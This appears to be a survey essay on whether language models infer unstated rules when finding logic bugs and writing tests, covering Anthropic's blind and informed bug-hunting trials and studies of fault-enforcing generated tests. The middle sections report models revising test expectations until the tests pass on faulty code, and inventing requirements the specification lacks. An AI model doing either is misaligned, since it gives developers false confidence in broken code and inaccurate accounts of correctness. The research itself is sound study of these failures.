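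On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than the two other systems that Luo and colleagues tried. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them, so for those 16, readers don't have to rely on the researchers' opinion that the code was wrong.

A fuzzer can show that a rule doesn't always hold, but not whether anyone intended it to. In Little CMS, the eventual memory error shows that the rule was intended, but a failed assertion about who may read an invoice wouldn't show whether anyone intended that rule.

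### Unusual rules and shared mistakes

All these methods rely to some extent on common practice, so they can go wrong when an application has good reasons to differ from others or when many developers make the same mistake.

The X11 experiment is a small example of legitimate differences, because three of the five programs that broke the rule were working as their developers wanted. `LookupDict` is another example. An unusual intention has a low prior probability, P(intent), in the formula, so inferring it requires strong evidence from the code.

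Shared mistakes are harder to detect, because they look like evidence for the wrong rule. Engler and colleagues found that programmers had copied one error, a failure to release a lock, into five device drivers, and another error into seven places. They also describe a commercial system in which four pieces of code checked whether a function had failed, although only an early version of it could fail. Later programmers had copied the old checks. A rule inferred from those checks would have reflected an outdated intention.

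Copying can make one decision look like several. Suppose all five routes for some type of record lack an owner check, and there is again a 10% chance that the developers wanted those records to be public. If the developers wrote each route separately and forgot each check independently, the chance that all five omissions are mistakes would be about one in 35 million. But if they wrote one route and copied it four times, they only had to forget once, and the chance is still 15%. A tool that treats the copied routes as independent evidence will greatly underestimate the chance of a mistake. A model that infers the expected results of its tests from faulty code runs a similar risk.

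Comparing code with other applications helps find mistakes that are confined to one project. JaCoB consistently ignores the password, but almost no other application with a login does. The same comparison can also make legitimate differences look like mistakes, as with the accounts office, which differs from most services that handle invoices. A comparison within one project, like Armillotta and colleagues' filter, can miss mistakes that the project makes consistently. Using both comparisons would show where they disagree, but neither would reveal a mistake that the whole industry makes.

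Language models have an advantage over tools that count patterns when an unusual rule is written down only once. A comment that all staff may view invoices would do little for such a tool, but it should be enough for a careful reader. In the earlier case, where only 1% of such routes are public, the missing check has a 66% probability of being a bug. If developers are 50 times as likely to write that comment when invoices are shared as when they aren't, the comment lowers the probability to about 4%. Models may give such evidence too little weight, since Armillotta and colleagues found that they tend to call for the usual safeguards even in projects that don't need them.

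If an unusual rule has left no trace in the code, comments, documents or recorded use, none of these methods can recover it.

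## What happens when the model is told the rule

In a December 2026 experiment on logic bugs, Anthropic measured how much a missing rule matters by testing a model with and without it. In the blind trials, the model had to work out the broken rule from the source code. In the informed trials, the researchers also gave it the rule. Using the method that did best in the blind trials, the model found 11 of 21 known bugs in those trials and 20 when it was given the rule.

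### Scoring against the developers' repair

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the bugs became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs, and eight from image-png, a library for PNG images. Three came from zstd and one from Brotli, which both compress data. The model received each library's code from before the repair, but not the repair itself. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers scored them only after the run ended.

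An input counted as a success if the faulty and repaired versions gave different outputs or return values for it. For example, if a library gets the colours wrong in certain rare images, nothing crashes, but the two versions return different pictures. Using the developers' repair as the test oracle takes little effort, but it works only for bugs that somebody has already fixed. For new bugs, people have to judge whether the behaviour is wrong. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe sending each high-priority report to three experts and dropping any report that one of them was unsure about. Review took an average of an hour per bug.

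The researchers ran each method three times on each bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded. Finding 11 of 21 bugs therefore means that between 11 and 33 of the 63 runs succeeded, or 17% to 52%. AnonVul's agents had only one attempt under each condition, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Four methods with and without the rule

In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue in ordinary language that the program always obeys a rule, and any step that fails points to a possible bug. Suppose the rule is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. The model goes through the compressor's cases and argues that each one preserves the data. If one case stores a length in a field too small for the longest possible input, the argument fails there, and the model can try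 a file of that length. No separate program checks the reasoning, but a mistaken argument gets no credit unless it leads to an input that exposes a bug.

The other two methods use conventional tools. In the fuzzing trials, the model wrote checks and a fuzzer generated inputs to test them. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols instead of actual values, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and solves them to find an input that follows that path. If a program fails only when the square of a positive input is 1,369, a fuzzer has to generate 37 by chance, while a symbolic execution engine can solve the equation.

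All the results below are for Claude Mythos 5, out of 21 bugs.

| Method | Found blind | Found informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading. Pogorelec reports that the model found those bugs while reading the source code and that the engine confirmed only two.

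Chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. With informal proofs, all 13 bugs whose result changed went from missed to found. If the stated rule made no difference, all 13 would change in the same direction about once in 4,000 experiments. (This treats the bugs as independent, which isn't quite right when nine of them come from SQLite.)

The blind scores also range from 0 to 11 across methods, although the model and the code were the same. So a blind score partly reflects the procedure and isn't a fixed measure of how well the model infers rules. Fuzzing probably did badly because a fuzzer can run an input that triggers the bug and fail to detect it if none of its checks covers the broken rule. Even with the rule, the fuzzer has to generate such an input.

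Proofs may have gained more than code review because a proof needs a definite statement to start from. If the model picks a rule the code happens to obey, it can prove that rule and still miss the bug. Once it has the right rule, the proof has to cover every case. But the two methods differ by only three bugs when the model isn't told the rule and by one when it is, so the larger gain could also be luck.

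### What else a stated rule gives away

The nine extra bugs that code review found don't isolate the effect of having to infer the rule, because stating the rule also narrows the model's search. In a billing service with 220 routes, a model told that customers may read only their own invoices can focus on the few routes that return invoices. A rule about transparent pixels would similarly let it skip most of an image library.

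A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that finding a bug requires reaching the right code, knowing the rule, and building an input that demonstrates the violation. Then

blind score = a × r × d

informed score = b × d

where a is the share of bugs for which the model reaches the right code without help, b is that share when it has the rule, r is the share of rules it can work out once it is looking at the right code, and d is the share of violations it can then demonstrate. If d is the same in both conditions, dividing one equation by the other gives

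r = (11/20) × (b/a)

A stated rule shouldn't make the model less likely to reach the right code, so b/a is at least 1 and r is at least 55%. If the model reaches the right code for 70% of the bugs when blind and for all of them when informed, r is 79%. If it reaches the right code for only 55% when blind and for all when informed, r is 100%, and the whole difference comes from the rule directing the model to the right code. The code-review results therefore fit a model that works out anywhere from 55% to 100% of the rules once it reaches the right code.

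Stating the rule also tells the model which of many bugs to look for. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the models and methods together found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. A blind run got no credit for finding any of them, so some of the blind misses may be runs that found a different bug. If many of the 189 were logic bugs that the models found without help, that would also suggest that the models inferred more rules correctly than the blind scores show.

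The scoring ignores false alarms, so a run that submits 999 useless inputs and one good one gets the same credit as a run that submits only the good one. The scoring therefore can't show whether the model would also report a rule that the developers never adopted, which was a serious problem for ABSENTIA's agents.

The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. This is probably true in most cases, but with up to 3,000 inputs per bug for each method, some successes could be accidental. A model might wrongly suspect that a library mishandles images one pixel wide, and submit a file that happens to trigger a different bug in the same code. Accidents would raise the blind score more than the informed score, which was already close to its maximum, so the true gap could be wider than nine bugs.

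A model could also understand the rule but get no credit because it failed to build a working input. This was probably rare, since the informed proofs led to a working input for every bug. Checking the model's written explanations, as Armillotta and colleagues did, would help with both problems.

### Rules that anyone can look up

PNG, zstd and Brotli have published format specifications, and SQLite has extensive public documentation. When Mythos 5 found a bug blind, it may have known the rule before it read the code. It still had to notice that the code broke the rule, which can be difficult, but that is a different skill from reading a company's own software to work out what the company wants it to do.

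The blind scores are probably higher than the same model would achieve on a private company's business rules, since no public standard specifies, for example, who may read invoices in a particular accounts office. The informed scores should carry over better, because giving the model the rule removes most of the difference between a public convention and a private one. They would carry over less well if the company's rule was vague or if enforcing it involved many parts of a large application.

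The rules in these libraries are also less open to dispute. If decompressing a file doesn't return the original, the developers are very unlikely to say they intended that.

### Newer models and remembered bugs

Newer models did much better in the blind trials. The researchers gave nine models the code-review task. Pogorelec reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13.

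This counts against the view that the intended rule is missing, at least for these libraries. All the models read the same code, so Sonnet 4.5 had access to whatever allowed Mythos 5.2 to find 15 bugs. At most six of the 21 rules could be impossible to recover, unless Mythos 5.2 already knew about some of the bugs from its training data.

To check whether the models recalled the bugs from training, the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any source code. Antipov reports that the newer models recalled some of the old bugs. Memory would have to account for 14 bugs to explain all of Mythos 5.2's lead over Sonnet 4.5, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

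But the check could miss some kinds of memory. These are popular open-source projects, so the training data probably includes the repaired code. A model that can't describe a bug when asked might still detect that a few lines differ from the repaired version. Memory could also narrow the gap between blind and informed trials by helping more in the blind ones, where there was more room to improve, or widen it if a stated rule helped the model recall an old bug report.

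These results also don't show that newer models have become better at inference in particular. The comparison between models covers only blind trials, and newer models are also better at reading code and building inputs. If Sonnet 4.5 had known the rules, it might have found 18 of the bugs, which would mean its main problem was inference or direction, or it might have found three, which would mean its main problem was understanding the code. Informed trials for each model would settle this.

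### New bugs and the rules they broke

Claude found bugs that nobody had reported, so it can't have remembered them. That makes them useful evidence, but what they show depends on how much Claude had to infer to find them.

For the compiler of the Rust programming language, the rule was explicit from the start. The compiler should reject any program that could access invalid memory, unless the programmer has marked the risky part with the keyword `unsafe`. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers asked Claude to prove that programs without `unsafe` parts are type-safe, and that it found several dozen counterexamples. One is a five-line program that selects an element from an array of arrays and discards the inner array while still working out the element's position. The compiler accepts the program, which is left with a reference to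 freed memory.

The compiler had accepted such programs since April 2019, so the bug was hard to find even though the rule was public. Once the right program was found, it was easy to tell that its behaviour was wrong, because a tool called Miri detects the result as a use of freed memory. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, still asked developers who knew Rust well to check the example before he filed a report.

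The rule was also clear for the Linux eBPF verifier. eBPF lets people run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the verifier is supposed to reject any program that would be unsafe there. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 bugs that break this rule.

In one of these, from 2020, Antipov explains that the verifier applied a conclusion about null pointers to a comparison of only 32 bits. Pointers on modern computers have 64 bits, so a pointer that isn't null can still have 32 zeros in its lower half. The verifier could therefore approve a dangerous memory read, which let a local user gain extra privileges. Claude had to work out the unstated rule that a 32-bit comparison can't show that a pointer is null. It could do so by logic, without guessing what the developers preferred, because the rule follows from the verifier's purpose and from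 how computers store addresses.

Claude found the other two bugs by code review. A bug in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, allowed an attacker to replace firmware, the software built into a device, after Caliptra had checked it but before the device loaded it. Ensuring that only verified firmware runs is much of the reason for having such a component, so this rule is well known.

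The macOS bug is the closest of the four to an authorisation flaw. It was in DesktopServicesHelper, a helper program for Apple's file manager, the Finder, that runs with full administrator powers. Any local user could exploit the bug to change who owned system files and then take control of the computer. Apple attributed it to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events, and fixed it.

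A helper like this presumably exists to do some things that users can't do themselves, so Claude had to distinguish requests that Apple wanted to allow from those it didn't. But almost every operating system with separate user accounts stops ordinary users from taking over system files, so a model could have learned this rule from many systems other than Apple's. None of the four cases required Claude to infer an unusual policy like the one in the accounts office.

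### Separating the rule from the place

Earlier tests have also given models the rule and the location together. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a benchmark of nine bugs that Anthropic's Mythos had found. It included a bug only if another strong model could identify it when pointed at the code, then tested whether models could find it without hints. Several models could identify every bug when told both where to look and what to look for. If one of them then misses a bug without hints, it might have needed either the location or the rule.

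A better experiment would vary the two separately. The table shows how many of the 21 bugs Mythos 5 should find by code review under each of two simple explanations. The first and third rows match Anthropic's results, and the other two are predictions.

| What the model receives | If it can't infer the missing rules | If it lacks only direction |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 11 | 11 |
| Code and place | 11 | 20 |
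| Code and rule | 20 | 20 |
| Code, place and rule | 20 | 20 |

The two explanations differ only in the second row, which Anthropic's blind and informed trials don't cover. The result there would probably fall between 11 and 20. Comparing the second row with the fourth would measure the value of the rule alone, because the model already knows where to look in both. ABSENTIA's agents were in a situation like the second row when they received the routes for 27 flaws and found 19 of them. Nobody has tested how many of the other eight they would find if they knew the rule.

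Pointing to a function also suggests that something is wrong with it. To keep this hint from helping the models, the researchers could point to many functions, including some with no known bug and some that the developers have already repaired, and count false alarms as well as successes. They could also give some models a decoy, a different rule for the same function that the code obeys. If the decoy helped as much as the real rule, the real rule's benefit would come from extra attention to the function. The decoy would also show how often models trigger the known bug by accident.

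If a model fails even when given the code and the place to look, it may be bad at inferring the rule, or the files may not contain enough evidence to infer it. Testing experienced reviewers on the same files would help show which. If they found the flaws, the evidence was there and the model failed to use it.

The experiment would need many more than 21 bugs. If five of the 21 changed from missed to found and none changed the other way, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The experiment would also need private software with policies that the model couldn't have learned from a public standard. The researchers could build pairs of applications with the same invoice handler, one for a billing service and one for an accounts office, and put the evidence of who may read invoices outside the handler, such as on a help page. A model would have to report the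 handler in the billing application but not in the accounts office's.

In such an application, the faulty code is in the handler and the evidence for the rule is on the help page. Pointing a model to the handler doesn't help it find the help page, so the researchers should test a hint about each one separately. A model that succeeds only when pointed to the help page can apply the rule but needs help finding it.

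## Whether models treat existing behaviour as the correct behaviour

When a help page says that invoices are private but the code shows them to everyone, a model that reads both has to work out which is wrong. If models tend to treat existing code as correct, they could miss the flaw even after reading the rule.

Some earlier results suggest the opposite tendency. Agents that audited code for authorisation flaws often called for safeguards that the project didn't need. But those agents were told to look for flaws, and models that write tests usually aren't.

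### Where a test's expected value comes from

A test runs the code on an input and compares the result with an expected value. That value should come from what the developers intended, but the code shows only what the program does. Suppose a shop promises 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a programmer writes this function:

```
def total(order):
    if order > 100:
        return order * 0.9
    return order
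```

The function should use `>=` instead of `>`. As written, it charges $100 for an order of exactly $100, when the shop promised to charge $90. Four possible tests behave differently on the faulty and repaired versions:

| Test | On the faulty code | On the repaired code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total(100) == 90` | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| `total(100) == 100` | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
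| `total(200) == 180` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `total(200) == 150` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

A fault-enforcing test gives developers false confidence in the faulty code, and when someone repairs the fault, the test fails and makes the repair look like a mistake.

The value 100 is easy to get, since anyone can run the function and copy the answer. The value 90 requires knowing what the shop promised. (Daikon has a similar limit, because it learns its rules from what a program does in recorded runs.)

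Copying expected values from the code can be reasonable. If 98% of the conditions in a program are what the developers wanted, a model that always does this will nearly always be right. But its tests will all pass, so they will never reveal a fault. A model that writes `total(100) == 100` without having seen the shop's promise may have made the best available guess. To show that models favour the code too much, an experiment has to give them some evidence of the real rule.

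Copying existing behaviour into tests can also cause problems when the code is correct. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, discusses tests for a sorting function whose specification doesn't define the order of items with equal keys. A test that requires one order for those items will reject other correct implementations.

### Early evidence from judging assertions

An assertion is the line of a test that states the expected result. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral) code from 24 Java repositories, along with a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. They tested all four combinations of right and wrong code with right and wrong assertions. The wrong code contained small injected faults.

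The models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty, which shouldn't happen if they judged assertions by what the code was meant to do. When given the whole class and its documentation, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions beside correct code and 39% beside faulty code. The other three models' rates fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. The team later repeated this part with GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, and its rate fell from 92% to 65%.

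When both the code and the assertion were wrong, the models correctly rejected 77% to 96% of the assertions. This doesn't show that they knew the intended behaviour. The wrong assertions weren't chosen to match the injected faults, so a model could usually reject one by comparing it with the code.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the effect. It asked whether the assertion was correct "given the previous data", which included the code, so a model could reasonably take it to mean "will this test pass?" But GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern even when the researchers warned it that the code might be buggy.

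The models were also less accurate when names were uninformative. The team took 1,000 developer-written tests and replaced test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with names like `test0`, and variable names with names like `var0`. Accuracy fell by 2.4 to 15.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for GPT-4o-mini, from 62.5% to 47.1%. A name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` practically states the expected result, so the models did use evidence of intent when the test supplied it.

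### Tests that lock a fault in

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) is the most detailed study of fault-enforcing tests. Regression tests record a program's current behaviour so that developers notice if a later change breaks something. The study simulated developers who submit a faulty change, have a model write regression tests for it, and accept the tests without checking them.

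The study used 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept. Fifty came from SciPy (a scientific computing library), 50 from Qiskit (a quantum computing framework), and 45 from pandas (a data analysis library). The researchers injected small faults into the changed code, for example by altering a comparison or a constant. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model shown both the correct and the faulty function could write a test that caught it.

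Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for each faulty change. It received the code from before and after the change, but not the correct version.

| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so the function raised an error whenever someone called it with its default settings. Haiku wrote a test that expected this error. Developers rarely want a function to fail by default, so the model had some evidence that the behaviour was wrong. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected an error, but even without those, enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as revealing ones.

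Charoosaei and colleagues put each fault back into later versions of the project and reran the test to see how long such tests kept enforcing the fault. Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still did so at the end of the project's history. Only seven of 2,480 tests came to detect the fault instead.

These figures mostly reflect how rarely anyone rewrote the affected lines. The faults were never in the real projects, so no user could report them and no developer could fix them. The projects' own tests did eventually fail on 36% of the faults in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas, and those failures might have led a developer to the fault. The study shows that enforcing tests don't correct themselves as a project changes, but it doesn't show how long a real fault would last.

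The team also combined faults from many pull requests in one codebase, with up to 24 present at once. At the end of these simulated histories, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, and the projects' own tests had caught at least 14% to 30%.

### How much comes from the workflow

Haiku had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. Suppose the model first writes `total(100) == 90`. The test fails, so the model changes 90 to 100. The study would count the final test as fault-enforcing, although the model's first expectation was right.

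A test that passes on the faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The table includes revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last turn. Ordinary tools would have discarded them, a problem that *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the "Regression Only Trap". Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule contributes to the gap between enforcing and revealing tests. They don't report how often Haiku's first attempts were right, which would better measure the model's own tendency.

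Injected faults are also only a proxy for real ones. The team found that many of the faults Haiku's tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic, so the tests might reveal real faults even less often. A stronger model might notice more faults, or it might just be better at making the tests pass, as the workflow requires.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, avoided both problems. They used real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects, and in their main experiments they didn't require the tests to pass. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 faulty methods and, separately, for the repaired versions. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, giving 13 set-ups.

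Of the tests the models wrote from the faulty code, 3.8% enforced the bug and 3.0% revealed it. That is a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, compared with 3.5 to 1 or more for Charoosaei and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and bugs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the workflow caused much of the larger gap in their experiment.

An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), exaggerated the problem for a different reason. It counted every test that passed on faulty code as misled by that code. Zhao and colleagues found that 94% of these tests also passed on the repaired code, as `total(200) == 180` does, so they didn't enforce incorrect behaviour.

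### Hiding the code and asking for doubt

A test indicates whether a model followed the code or the intention only if it distinguishes the faulty version of a method from the repaired one. Of these tests, 95% matched the repaired version when the models had read the repaired code, and 43% did when they had read the faulty code. A model that always copied the code would have scored 100% and 0%, and one that ignored the code would have scored the same both times.

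Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies, and the table gives the average results across the 13 set-ups. The first column of figures is the share of distinguishing tests that matched the repair, calculated from their counts.

| What the model had when writing tests | Tests matching the repair | Faulty methods caught, out of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 43% | 45 |
| Faulty code and instructions to look for bugs first | 44% | 54 |
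| Faulty code and a description of its purpose | 45% | 52 |
| Neither code nor description | 60% | 55 |
| Description only | 62% | 73 |
| Description only, written after looking for bugs | 72% | 87 |

In every row, the model also had the method's name, its inputs and other code from the same class. A model had written each description from the faulty code, so the descriptions contained no information from the developers beyond what was already in the code.

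Asking the models to doubt the code, or adding a description beside it, helped only slightly when the models could still see the code. Replacing the code with a description helped much more. The best approach was to have the model look for mistakes, describe what the method should do, and then write tests from that description alone.

One bug was in a method that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java can store text in several types of object, and the method should return true for "abc" stored in two different types, but the faulty version returned false. When shown this code, a model wrote a test that expected false, but when given only a model-written description of the method, it wrote one that expected true.

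Two reviewers checked all 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after looking for bugs. They judged that 62% described the correct behaviour and 15% preserved the bug. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 47% and 21%. So these models could often work out the intended behaviour from faulty code, although the bugs were public and the models may also have remembered the repairs. This makes it harder to blame the poor tests on an inability to infer what the code should do. In many cases, the models seem to have had the right rule available but followed the code instead when they could see it.

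But only 80 of Gemini's 198 correct descriptions of the rule led to a test that caught the bug. A test also has to use an input that triggers the bug, such as 100 rather than 200 for the discount function.

Models that wrote a larger share of revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of enforcing tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72). This makes sense, because a model that can work out exactly what code does can also reproduce its mistakes exactly. More capable models may therefore need more protection from faulty code. But all eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at noticing when code looks wrong.

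The best method also slightly raised the share of tests that failed on both versions, from 16% to 18%, partly because models sometimes invented requirements.

### When the description and the code disagree

The clearest evidence that models favour code comes from an experiment that gave them the intended behaviour in writing. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for short Python tasks and kept only the programs that gave wrong answers. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model wrote tests from the task description, from the faulty program, or from both. The models could revise tests that wouldn't compile, but the tests didn't have to pass.

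When models had only the description, their tests caught about 25% of the faults. Also giving them the faulty program lowered this by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Models given both did only 1.9 points better on average than models given the program alone.

In many of the tests written with access to the code, the input made the faulty program give a wrong answer, but the model had also written the wrong expected value. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, but they caught the most, so the choice of inputs doesn't explain why the models with access to the code failed.

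Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis also tried having the models reason step by step, check their own tests, or summarise the code first. The models still saw the code in each case, and they caught 13 to 16 points fewer faults than when they saw only the description. Even with a deliberately vague description and no code, they did better than with a full description and the code, catching 11 to 14 points more faults on one set of simple tasks.

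These results matter for coding agents, which often write a program and then its tests in one session. In a simulation of this, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. Writing the tests in a fresh session with only the original request would be an easy improvement.

Hiding the program from the model wouldn't solve everything. Even the tests written from descriptions missed three-quarters of the faults, though the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to trigger. A model may also misread a description the same way when it writes the tests as when it wrote the program, even if it can't see the program.

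### Hiding the code is not enough

Without the code, a model still needs some other source for its expected values. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested this directly. Two Claude models wrote small functions from short requests that left out some edge cases, and 30 of the 48 functions turned out to be faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing any of the functions. The number of faulty functions it caught depended on what else it received:

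- With only the request, it caught none.
- With the request and instructions to plan its tests case by case, it caught 2.
- With the request and instructions to test invalid inputs and edge cases, it caught 18.
- With the intended rules in a paragraph, it caught 27.
- With the rules in a list and one test for each, it caught all 30.

When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, the model caught only 6. The content of the rules therefore mattered much more than the format or the planning.

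This resembles Anthropic's blind and informed trials and has a similar weakness. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote requests that omitted the rules they later tested, so the model often had little basis for inferring them. But in six other tasks, they took the rules from published standards, such as the one for ISBN book numbers. The model caught every faulty function when it was given the rules, and 32% when it was given only the edge-case instructions.

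Without the rules, the model also rejected correct code. On three tasks with less obvious rules, a third of its checks on correct functions were false alarms, compared with none when it had the rules. One function turned column numbers into spreadsheet letters, and in all three runs the model expected an error for column 0, while the reference version returned an empty string. The written rules covered only positive numbers, so the model had made up this requirement.

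Written requirements seem to help with real bugs too, although the evidence is thin. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models plain-language requirements for ten bugs, but not the code. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, gave the result the requirement called for 89% of the time. However, Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements by studying the repairs, so someone had already worked out the intended behaviour.

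### Tests that are supposed to fail

Another remedy is to change which tests a tool keeps. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the code before a change and fail afterwards. Such a test may have caught a bug, or the developer may have intended the behaviour to change.

In the simpler version of the system, the model treats every change as if it were a bug and writes tests to expose the difference. This produced a failing test for 4.0% of changes. In the other version, the model infers the purpose of a change from its title, summary and code. It then lists ways the developer could have got the change wrong, writes a faulty version for each, and writes tests to catch those versions. At least one of these tests failed on the actual change in 7.9% of cases.

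A higher rate of failing tests doesn't necessarily mean more bugs, so the team asked engineers whether they had intended the new behaviour in 41 of the failures. Eight were bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers reported that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. The system still takes its expected values from code, on the assumption that the version before the change was right, so it can't find the fault in the discount function if that fault predates the change.

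## Whether the gap appears in requirements and underspecified tasks

The engineers at Meta could say whether they had intended a change, because they had made it. A coding agent that receives a short request has to work out what somebody else intended. If models are generally bad at inferring unstated intentions, incomplete requests should give them as much trouble as business-logic flaws do. One big difference is that an agent can often ask the person who made the request.

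### What clients leave out

Human developers had this problem long before language models. For *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 228 organisations in ten countries in 2014 and 2015. One person from each organisation chose the five most serious problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, with 109 votes (48%), ahead of poor communication with the customer (41%). It was the only problem to reach the top three among organisations of every size, whether they planned their projects in advance or worked in short cycles. Of the 109 respondents who chose it, 43 said it was a major cause of project failure. They most often blamed the inexperience or weak qualifications of the people who gather requirements.

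The survey collected opinions from invited participants, about a third of them in Brazil, and didn't measure how many requirements the analysts missed. The category also combines needs nobody expressed with needs somebody expressed but nobody wrote down. Still, people evidently often fail to find out what other people want, so a model that misses some unstated needs isn't necessarily doing worse than a human analyst.

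Clients leave things out for several reasons. The owner of a hair salon who wants a booking system may think it too obvious to mention that one stylist can't serve two customers at once. She may have a sense of which customers should get the popular times but be unable to explain it. Or she may never have considered what the system should do when a stylist calls in sick.

Analysts usually try to bring such needs out in interviews. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the analyst decides whom to interview and why, asks the questions, records the answers, and turns them into requirements. Trainee analysts practise by playing both client and analyst and by studying common mistakes. Researchers have also studied how ambiguity in an interview can bring out tacit knowledge, which is what a client knows but hasn't said. If the salon owner wants the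 system to show which stylists are "free", an analyst might ask whether that includes stylists on their lunch break, and might learn that some stylists skip lunch for regular customers, which the owner hadn't thought to mention.

Developers then fill many of the remaining gaps informally. Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026) argue in *Mind the Intent Gap* that a thin written request rarely did much harm when a human developer received it, because the developer knew the system, remembered earlier discussions and could ask a colleague. An agent has only its training and whatever the team gives it for the task, and the person prompting it may not know the answer either. They base this argument on experience at one company and have not yet tested it in a controlled experiment.

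### When it makes sense to ask

To handle an incomplete request well, an agent needs to guess what the user probably wants, notice when that guess is too risky to act on, and ask a question that settles the matter. A simple rule relates these three abilities. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. If the user knows the answer, the agent should ask when

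(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose 95% of users who ask a coding agent to remove duplicates want to keep one copy of each item, and a wrong guess would waste ten minutes. Guessing then wastes half a minute on average, so the agent shouldn't ask a question that takes the user a minute to answer. Now suppose the user asks the agent to delete the old database, and the agent is again 95% sure which one that is. If restoring a database deleted by mistake would take 100 hours, guessing wastes five hours on average, so the agent should ask.

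A model can be good at guessing intentions and still score badly on incomplete requests, either because it doesn't account for L or because it detects the risk but asks a question the user can't answer. A low score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model is bad at inferring intentions.

### What a missing detail costs

A task is underspecified when the request leaves out information the agent needs to know which result the user wants. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made such tasks from 500 real requests for changes to open-source Python projects. They used a language model to replace each request with a summary that left out the important details. Agents then attempted the change with the full request, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user to question. The simulated user was another model, which had the full request and the names of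 the files that needed to change. Each project's own tests determined whether the change worked.

All six models did worst with only the summary and best with the full request. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full requests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the agents were told that the user had hidden some details and that they should ask about them. The figures therefore show how well the models use answers, but are little evidence of whether they would have asked unprompted.

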